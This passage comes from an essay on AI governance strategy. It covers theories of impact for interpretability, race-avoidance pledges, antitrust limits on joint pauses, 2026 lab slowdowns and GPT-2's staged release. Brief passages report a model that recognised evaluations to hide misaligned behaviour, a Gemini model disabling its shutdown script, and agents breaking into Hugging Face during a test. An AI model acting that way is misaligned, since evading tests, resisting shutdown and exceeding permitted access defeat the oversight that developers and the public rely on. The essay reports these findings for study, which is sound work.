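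Dafoe wanted the field to draw on more than one perspective and to become a "Metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island". Keeping several perspectives is sensible when nobody knows which is right, but it makes the method less useful for choosing what to work on. Dafoe admitted that setting priorities is easier for people who give most topics no weight.

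### Papers or people

In Dafoe's model, research has an effect in two stages. Researchers first produce assets, and later someone such as a chief executive, a general or a diplomat uses them to make an important decision. An asset may be a technical solution, a strategic insight, a shared sense of the danger, or an adviser whom the decision-maker trusts.

Dafoe described a "product model" of research, which counts only the written answers to specific questions. It suits vaccine research, where the value of a usable vaccine is obvious. He preferred a field-building model, which also counts the expertise that researchers gain, the people they train, and the authority and contacts that let them be heard. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. He thought the product mattered more in AI safety research, but still accounted for less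 than half of the value.

Dafoe's estimate can change which project a donor should fund. Suppose an ordinary governance project is worth 100 units, 20 of them from its report, and a consultant offers a report twice as good but will train nobody and make no contacts. On the product model, which counts only the report, the consultant is twice as good a buy. On Dafoe's estimate, the ordinary project is worth 2.5 times as much as the consultant's, or 100 units against 40.

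He offered no data for the 80%, only his own judgement and two arguments. The first was that he had learned a great deal about the international control of AI that he could not easily write down but could use when needed. The second was a historical example. H. G. Wells's 1913 sketch of atomic bombs helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that the world would need to control them, but the negotiations of 1945–46 depended on bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union, technical details and the character of a few individuals. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on experts such as Robert Oppenheimer. Leslie Groves almost blocked it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly.

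This history supports Dafoe's view that experts need access to people in power, but it doesn't support any particular percentage. It is also partly evidence against his view, since Wells's contribution was a book and the experts of 1946 failed despite their access. Academic papers sometimes change policy directly, as economists' work on auctions did when governments began to auction radio licences. Academics like Dafoe also benefit when donors value training as well as results.

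The impact of the written work is hard to separate from the other 80%. Dafoe thought researchers should probably still aim to write good papers, because doing so builds their skill and standing. If the papers were worthless, much of the other 80% would disappear too. He also expected the written work to matter more as problems became urgent and someone had to draft an actual rule or institution, so its share has probably grown since 2020.

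### Interpretability, step by step

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected about 20 arguments for why interpretability research might prevent a catastrophe. He took several from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's account of what a leading interpretability researcher thought. Developers could use interpretability tools to check a finished model for deception before releasing it, or to steer a model away from deception during training. Regulators could write better rules if they had tools for auditing models. Rival developers might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems.

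Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments. Speeding up other alignment research came first and auditing for deception second. Enabling regulation and enabling coordination between developers came last out of 19. He warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously, but the group was most hopeful about uses that a developer could adopt alone.

Rohin Shah, in the comments on Nanda's longlist, argued that the value of auditing depends heavily on other developers. If an audit finds that a model is safe, the developer could have skipped the audit. If it finds that the model is dangerous, the developer holds it back, and a less careful developer causes the disaster instead. The audit helps only if other people were unsure about the danger, the evidence convinces most of them, and the extra time prevents the disaster. Using the tools in training involves fewer steps, requiring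 only that training would otherwise produce a deceptive model and that the tools prevent this. Shah added that the probability of each step matters as well as the number of steps. Nanda doubted that the tools would keep working once developers trained against them.

A year later Shah decided that he had understated the value of auditing. If rivals know that a company audits its models in depth, they have less fear that it will release something dangerous and less reason to race it. This works only if rivals can see the audit and believe it, which depends on standards and inspection as much as on interpretability.

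Some developers may adopt interpretability for commercial reasons. Amodei pointed out in a 2025 essay that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps them from using models nobody can explain. Demand from such customers could fund a good deal of research. But a lender needs only reasons that satisfy a court, which are easier to provide than proof that a very capable model has no hidden aims.

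### A governance proposal under the same test

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) describes how governance ideas are meant to be put into practice. Strategy researchers choose goals, tactics researchers devise plans, and others turn the plans into precise requests, argue for them and carry them out. Clarke guessed that only about 60 people were doing AI governance work out of concern for the very long term.

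One of the plans Clarke mentioned was the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. It was meant to spread the benefits of AI and weaken the incentive to race. In terms of the 2013 race model, a credible clause would lower enmity, and with it the risk of disaster, because the losers would share in the winner's profits.

The intended outcome is a slower and safer race, and company boards and their shareholders decide whether to sign. They need a sound legal text and a reason to sign it. Signing costs least while nobody knows who will win, because each company then gives up only a small chance of a fortune. Rivals must also believe today that the winner will pay later, when it may be the richest organisation in the world with the best lawyers. Legal scholars can write the text, but their work does much less to convince rivals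 that the winner will pay, which is probably the weakest step.

Clarke also cited a proposal that governments keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. This proposal has a correspondingly narrower effect, but the path to it is shorter, because only a few governments have to decide and each has an obvious interest in avoiding an accidental launch.

### Long chains, convenient stories and failed plans

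Small errors in estimating each step compound over a long chain. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of success, the whole chain has a 17% chance. If the true figure for each step is 60% or 80%, the chain's chance is 8% or 33%. Nanda's remedy was to keep many routes in mind instead of relying on one fragile chain. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance, there is a 23% chance that at least one succeeds. But routes often share a step. If all five depend on interpretability tools that have only a 25% chance of working, and each route's overall chance is still 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 17%.

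People can also fit a theory of impact to work they have already chosen. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, suspected this had happened on a large scale. As a teacher of AI safety courses, he noticed that 14 of the 16 final projects in one training programme were on interpretability. He said he had entered the field himself wanting to use his background in mathematics and machine learning. He argued that, for much of Nanda's list, interpretability was not the most direct way to the goal. Someone who wants developers to coordinate, for instance, would do better to work on governance or persuade experts. He added that a theory of impact should include possible harms, such as false confidence in a model or discoveries that speed up AI development.

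Governance researchers are open to the same suspicion. Clarke credited nearly every kind of work with both direct and indirect benefits, so work on a policy that nobody adopts still trains people and builds connections. That is often true, but if every failure counts as field-building, no result can show that someone chose the wrong work. Dafoe himself warned that researchers seeking grants have reason to tell a compelling story about their intended work.

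He went further and predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". He still defended planning because planners learn about the complications and are ready to write a better plan when the time comes. On this view, the written conclusions are less valuable, which fits his 80%.

Replying to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo said he thought alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning back from desired outcomes and too little following whatever taught them something. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, he argued, and Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical results. Yet he agreed that too many junior researchers had probably chosen interpretability. That judgement requires some view of what the field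 is for, even if individual scientists are better off ignoring that question.

### Shorter chains since 2025

Nanda later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said the most ambitious version of the field, a deep and reliable understanding of what models think, was probably dead. Around the start of that December, his team announced a change of method in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers now start from a theory of change, another name for a theory of impact. They pick an intermediate goal on the path to the intended effect, then a task on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. If curiosity leads them elsewhere, they aim to check within about two weeks whether they have found anything useful.

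Their favourite example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found and subtracted the internal signal that distinguished tests from real use, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. The company needed that figure to judge the model before release, so the research had a short path to the release decision.

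Working this way also led the team to cut back on work it had already chosen, so the analysis wasn't just a justification made up afterwards. According to Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his group spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into understandable parts, and learned little. It then tested their practical uses. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team made the autoencoders a lower priority.

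Nanda also gave more weight to persuading people than the 2022 group had. He argued that companies won't respond properly to alarming model behavior without a rigorous account of what happened and why. His team had investigated a Gemini model that sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read its reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, which an executive would need to know when deciding whether to raise an alarm.

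Researchers now routinely include theories of impact when they describe their work. In the 2023 workshop exercise *Impact stories for model internals*, interpretability researchers worked through how their research could have an impact, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes a theory of change with its account of pragmatic interpretability.

### Did the method favour governance?

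Theory-of-impact analysis made it hard to miss that the technical plan of 2016 said little about why developers would use a solution. Anyone who writes down who decides and what they need will run into that question. The gap between research and use is small when the same developer does both, as with Anthropic's test. It is large when the benefit depends on rivals, and narrowing it then usually means governance work.

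Charbel-Raphaël went further, arguing that enough coordination would prevent a catastrophe by itself, whereas perfect interpretability would not, because someone could still ignore it. This compares two extremes. Coordination that strong would have to stop every dangerous project for as long as alignment remained unsolved, and a donor choosing the next grant needs to know how much progress toward it the money would buy.

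Governance did not do especially well in 2022 when held to the same standard. A reader of Clarke's survey doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone from strategy to implementation. Governance looked better partly because Dafoe and Clarke gave it credit for training people and building connections, while Charbel-Raphaël asked interpretability researchers to show that their work was the most direct route to impact. But Dafoe estimated that more than half the value of safety research also lies outside its papers. Much of governance's advantage disappears if both fields get equal credit for these indirect benefits.

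Ngo thought the bias was real and harmful. In a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement, he wrote that most of the AI safety field seemed to be optimising for persuasive memos to politicians, and no longer even aspired to solve misalignment. Other researchers answered that modest, practical steps account for most progress and can reduce the risk substantially. Who is right depends mainly on how hard alignment is. If it needs a scientific breakthrough, reasoning backward from a desired effect will tend to steer people away from the work that could produce one, because that work's usefulness is the hardest to trace in advance.

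## Pledges to slow or leave a race

In many plans for making AI safe, the least likely step is that a developer gives up speed or profit. Between 2017 and 2019, four proposals tried to make that step easier by preparing for it before competition became intense. In terms of the 2013 race model, a pledge can lower the enmity between teams, shrink the prize or reduce the number of teams. It can also build trust, which the model leaves out. But someone has to decide when a pledge applies, and someone has to be able to hold the developer to it.

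### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on the institute's *AI Principles*. Under the fifth principle, "Race Avoidance", teams that build AI should cooperate so that none skimps on safety standards.

The principle can work only through trust. A team that sees its rivals endorse it has slightly more reason to think they will take care too, but the prize, the enmity between teams and the number of teams stay the same. The principle applies at all times, with no event that triggers it, and nobody can enforce it. AI also had few safety standards in 2017, so a team accused of cutting corners could reply that it had met every existing standard. The California Legislature recited the principles in a resolution, *California ACR 96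 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), but such a resolution states an opinion and puts no duty on developers.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a much more demanding promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. It feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

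OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI, and to assist it instead, would reduce the number of teams in the race. In the model from the 2013 paper "Racing to the Precipice", if capability varies by up to 1.5 points and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, three bitter rivals face a 50% chance of disaster and two face 25%. If the teams know one another's capabilities, OpenAI's help would also widen the leader's advantage over the remaining rivals and let it take more care.

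OpenAI gave an example of when the clause might apply: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not say who would decide when that condition was met, so the decision would fall to its own leaders, who would have the most to lose by invoking the clause. They would also know less than the rival about its progress. Suppose the rival's staff have an unreleased model and put their chance of success at 60%, while OpenAI has seen only the rival's public products and puts it at 30%. OpenAI would keep competing in good faith. Even if both put the rival's chance at 60%, OpenAI might put its own at 65% and conclude that the rival would not get there first.

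OpenAI also said only that a typical condition "might be" those odds. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, which the two projects would have to negotiate at the height of the race.

"Success" means building AGI, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how hard it is to turn this definition into a test. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the test changed. According to press reports in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.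 In April 2026 the companies made their remaining payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison took this to be the end of the arrangement. The Charter has never provided for an outside panel like the one that Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, had for a time.

In OpenAI's Charter, "value-aligned" describes the rival project, not its AI system, and OpenAI didn't explain whose values count. It is unclear whether the term covers a company that publishes frank reports on its risks but guards its models badly, or a careful laboratory run by an undemocratic government. OpenAI could therefore reject almost any rival as not value-aligned without breaking its pledge. The pledge also doesn't apply if the leading project is careless, which is when the others have the strongest motive to hurry. Until a suitable rival appears, the Charter commits OpenAI to staying at the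 cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

The Charter gives outsiders no right to invoke the clause. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, so its board could in principle insist that the company follow the clause. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, only two of the Foundation board's 11 members do not also sit on the company's board. One of them, Paul Christiano, joined that September. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. But the company's board decides how to weigh them, as a scholar of non-profit accountability explained in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

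In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that no longer mentioned stepping aside for another project, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This improves on the Charter in one way, because OpenAI would not have to decide whether a rival deserved its help. But the principles include no trigger for this cooperation, and they leave OpenAI in the race. Altman also reserved the right to change them, as The Decoder pointed out in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, so rivals have little reason to rely on them.

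The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact, so the company had two public statements that differed on what it would do if a rival got ahead. By then Anthropic was an obvious candidate for the clause, since former OpenAI staff had founded it with safety as its purpose and it was competing with OpenAI for the lead. When Anthropic called for restraint that autumn, OpenAI matched one of its pledges and proposed shared limits, but both companies kept competing.

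### What would make restraint worthwhile

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, cited the Charter's clause as one way for companies to avoid a harmful race. They also asked more generally when a company would choose to be careful if it could not be sure its rivals would be.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. Let *a* be what a company gets if both do, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. A company that expects the other to be responsible with probability *p* should be responsible when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Askell and colleagues drew five conditions for cooperation from this: high trust (*p*), a large shared benefit (*a*), a small loss from being responsible alone (*b*), a small gain from exploiting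 a responsible rival (*c*), and a bad result for both if neither is responsible (*d*).

In an invented example, a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only the rival cuts corners, 8 if only the company does, and 4 if both do. The company should then be careful only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will be. Raising either payoff for being careful by two points, or lowering either payoff for cutting corners by two points, reduces that threshold to 50%. But if the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival is 12 instead of 8, the company does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival. Trust can't solve the problem in that case, which may arise when two developers are nearly level, so the payoffs themselves have to change.

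Any company could take steps towards these conditions without waiting for a trigger. Askell and colleagues recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, sharing research on safety problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Some enforcement would come from outside. They thought drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive. AI companies face weaker pressure, partly because customers cannot easily judge a model's safety.

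Industries have sometimes regulated themselves, with uneven results. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. The nuclear institute has the better reputation, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful penalties.

Askell and colleagues warned that real companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and may unintentionally break one themselves. They also assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which is uncertain. They expected repeated dealings to help companies cooperate, but very fast progress would make the race more like a single round.

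### Giving away part of the prize

The fourth proposal, the windfall clause, would change what the winner keeps. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies promise to donate only from profits they could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs that transform the economy. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, and in particular reduce any harm from the AI that generated the profits.

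The effect depends on the schedule of payments. Under an invented schedule, a company might owe nothing on its first $100 billion of yearly profit, 10% on the next $900 billion, and 50% on anything above $1 trillion. A company that made $1.5 trillion in a year would then owe $90 billion on the middle portion and $250 billion on the top one, for a total of $340 billion, or about 23% of its profit. If a company has a 1% chance of ever having such a year, the promise has an expected cost of $3.4 billion, and the company pays nothing until its yearly profit passes $100 billion.

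The remaining $1.16 trillion is still an enormous reason to finish first. The clause may also lower enmity less than it first appears to. Shared equally among eight billion people, $340 billion is a little over $42 each, which the owners of a losing company would hardly notice. It would lower enmity mainly among people who worry that one company will keep everything. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists another possible benefit of sharing profits this way, which is that laboratories can show they are serious about the common good.

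The trigger is clearer than the Charter's because accountants can check a profit figure, and a court could enforce the promise if it were a contract. But a company might renegotiate before the windfall arrives, and OpenAI's history gives some reason to expect this. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI capped Microsoft's return at 100 times the investment. According to the scholar writing in The Conversation, investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without such caps. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, long before it had any windfall to share.

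The OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of the new company's stock. If the company paid out $1.5 trillion in profits, the Foundation's share would be about $375 billion, slightly more than under the invented schedule. The public's benefit would depend on how the Foundation's directors spent the money.

### Is a joint slowdown legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn a few types without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements between competitors to limit output are the standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

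Even a court that weighed the benefits might not count safety among them. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

Felstead examined several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and developers of similar models pause too. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but no company can be sure the others will pause. A signed pact with checks and penalties would give them that assurance but would also prove that an agreement exists. A middle version, in which each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's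 failed test would still hold back another's products.

Askell and colleagues had already answered part of the antitrust objection. They argued that antitrust law protects competition because competition usually benefits consumers, but a race to cut safety can harm the public, as pollution does. Companies could also agree to take a certain level of care and still compete in research. These arguments defend shared safety standards well, but they are weaker as a defence of a pause, because a pause restricts the research itself.

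On this reasoning, the Windfall Clause is probably the safest of the specific pledges, because a company can adopt it alone and it doesn't limit what anyone produces. OpenAI could also decide by itself to stop competing. But the "case-by-case agreements" in OpenAI's Charter would be between direct competitors, about who builds AGI, so lawyers would have to examine them closely.

In September 2026, after leading developers endorsed a slower pace, Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that American competition specialists feared an unlawful agreement. Two days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. Felstead had warned that the prospect of years in court and triple damages could deter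 companies even from legal cooperation.

He thought that regulators could issue guidance on when courts should weigh a safety agreement's benefits. The cleanest solution would be an act of Congress requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He did not want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

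In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

Anthropic had its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed it when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leaders in the 2013 model likewise take only as much care as their lead allows when capabilities are public.

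In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that stopping alone would only change which company was in front. This promise is much weaker than the one it had dropped, but a rival could meet its condition, and Anthropic would lose less of its position by keeping it.

The next month OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood among developers to a motor race under a caution flag, though without any formal agreement to slow down. Axios and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*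 (2026) gives the details of Anthropic's later delay.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
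| November | Anthropic | The first main stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

These pauses show that companies can hold back while competing, as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts when the shared danger is high enough. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and none was keeping a promise to a rival. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its November delay, which recovered some of the lost time. The companies gave up much less than they would have by leaving the race or waiting as long as safety required.

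In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published his own plan on 12 September. He thought that AI's growing ability to build its successors was speeding up progress, and that a more capable group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could cause catastrophic damage. His plan had three parts:

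- Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this was "legally challenging" without government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

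Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. By 2026, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the remaining obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. At the end of September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police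 themselves.

The promise of access for evaluators was among the easiest to keep, because a company can let in outsiders without slowing down. OpenAI made the same promise. Yet in December the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality". The companies had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, a voluntary pledge can weaken even when keeping it would barely reduce a company's lead.

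On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and rules on the overall pace of AI development. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If every company had to wait 75 days, one that was two months ahead would keep its lead, which it could lose by pausing voluntarily.

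Amodei continued to reject a complete pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition had been met, as OpenAI would under its Charter. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice in time.

The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Both companies were now asking for rules that would bind them and their rivals. An Axios article, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

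David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while makers of small custom models could not. Congress could address much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models. But that would exempt smaller models that people can download and modify, which have also long worried safety advocates.

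## Publication norms: from openness to the staged release of GPT-2

Developers that keep racing still have to decide how much to publish. In 2015 most leading AI groups published much of their work, and some people thought that publishing even more would make AI safer. OpenAI, founded that year, was the best-known supporter of this view. By 2019 it was withholding a language model because it feared people would misuse it.

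### Openness as a safety strategy

OpenAI began as a non-profit, with donors promising $1 billion. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the text that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely", the only word in the sentence that allowed for holding something back.

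OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk argued that distributing powerful AI widely might protect people, because if everyone had it, no individual or small group could use it to dominate the rest. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about how open research should be. Many feared that too few people would control AGI and choose its values, a fear she considered justified.

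*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016; published in *Global Policy* in 2017) set out the case for caution about openness, by which Bostrom meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought the effects over the next few years would be mostly good, because any number of people can use the same software at little extra cost. Openness also suited companies that wanted to hire talented researchers, who like to publish work that shows their skill.

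Bostrom worried that if every developer had the same algorithms, more of them would be close to the front in the last stage before superintelligence, because they would differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose a safety method can be added only to a finished system and takes six months to install. Only a developer with a long lead could wait that long. Or suppose the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that for a while, perhaps long enough to arrange a global agreement, but in a close race it would lose its place at once.

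In the 2013 race model, this kind of openness narrows the range of skill among teams and lets more teams join. Two bitter rivals who know nothing about their own or each other's capability face a 25% chance of disaster when skill varies by up to 1.5 points. The chance rises to 50% if shared code narrows that range to one point, and to 67% if it also lets a third team join. Gan's 2026 model gives the opposite result, but only if every company publishes everything at once. Bostrom was mainly asking what happens when developers become somewhat more open.

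Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one group will monopolise the benefits of AI. He doubted that many AI systems would restrain one another, because systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw. Some technologies may also make attack easier than defence. If anyone with advanced biotechnology could cheaply make an organism that devastates the environment, every additional group with that ability would add to the danger. Openness might even help a small group reach superintelligence first. If the last step is one insight added to shared knowledge, a tiny team has a chance roughly in proportion to its size, whereas large teams have a much bigger advantage if every team must discover everything for itself.

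He concluded that the effects of openness depend on what a developer shares. Openness about safety methods and goals seemed good, as did letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans, but openness about code and science could make the race more dangerous. He thought the answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to want AI soon, even at some added risk to later generations.

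### Two reasons to publish less

In 2018 researchers began to worry about less exotic systems. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) warned that people could use AI to impersonate others with synthetic speech and video, or to launch drone attacks. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, the security company Endgame and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They urged researchers to consider misuse when deciding what to publish, and to learn from fields such as computer security that had faced the problem for longer. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

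The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the mathematical foundations of alignment, went much further that November. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted MIRI's director, Nate Soares, as saying that most results would stay inside the institute unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) said that the institute was looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process used to train AI systems, that would be easier to understand and align, and that it would not share the technical details anytime soon.

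Secrecy made sense if such research could also help people build powerful AI faster, as Bostrom feared basic science might. But it was hard to reconcile with MIRI's plan to clear up confusions about alignment in time for AI developers to use the results, because outsiders could not check the work or build on it. Soares guessed that most outsiders would think the work had only academic interest, and he said he was no longer putting much time into writing papers. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful partly because the field would learn from its consequences. Three months later, OpenAI ran its own experiment with the staged release of GPT-2.

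### GPT-2 in four instalments

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but said it would not release it, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and later released larger versions one at a time, a practice now known as staged release.

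| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Discussed publication norms with other organisations |
| May | 355 million | Worked with outside partners on misuse, bias and detection |
| August | 774 million | Waited for partners' findings and watched how people used the model |
| November | 1.5 billion | No further release: this was the full model |

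OpenAI expected larger models to write more reliably and therefore be more useful to people spreading false information. By releasing smaller models first, it could study the harm from one before deciding whether to release the next. With the May release it published samples written by the larger models and a simple program for detecting machine-written text, so that others could work on detection without the full model.

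Four research groups studied the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full version. The Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias. Researchers at Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin studied how convincing GPT-2's text was and how easily a program could detect it. OpenAI said in August that the groups' findings, or misuse of the model it had just released, could change its plan to publish the full version.

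In the Cornell study, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first stage, they gave each version of a story about North Korea to 125 people. With groups of that size, the true gap could be anything from about 1 to 21 percentage points. The researchers also tested models of different sizes on different days, so differences between the models may partly reflect who took part. Because a person chose among GPT-2's samples, much as a real propagandist would, the study shows what a person could do with GPT-2, which was OpenAI's main concern, but not what the model would write unaided.

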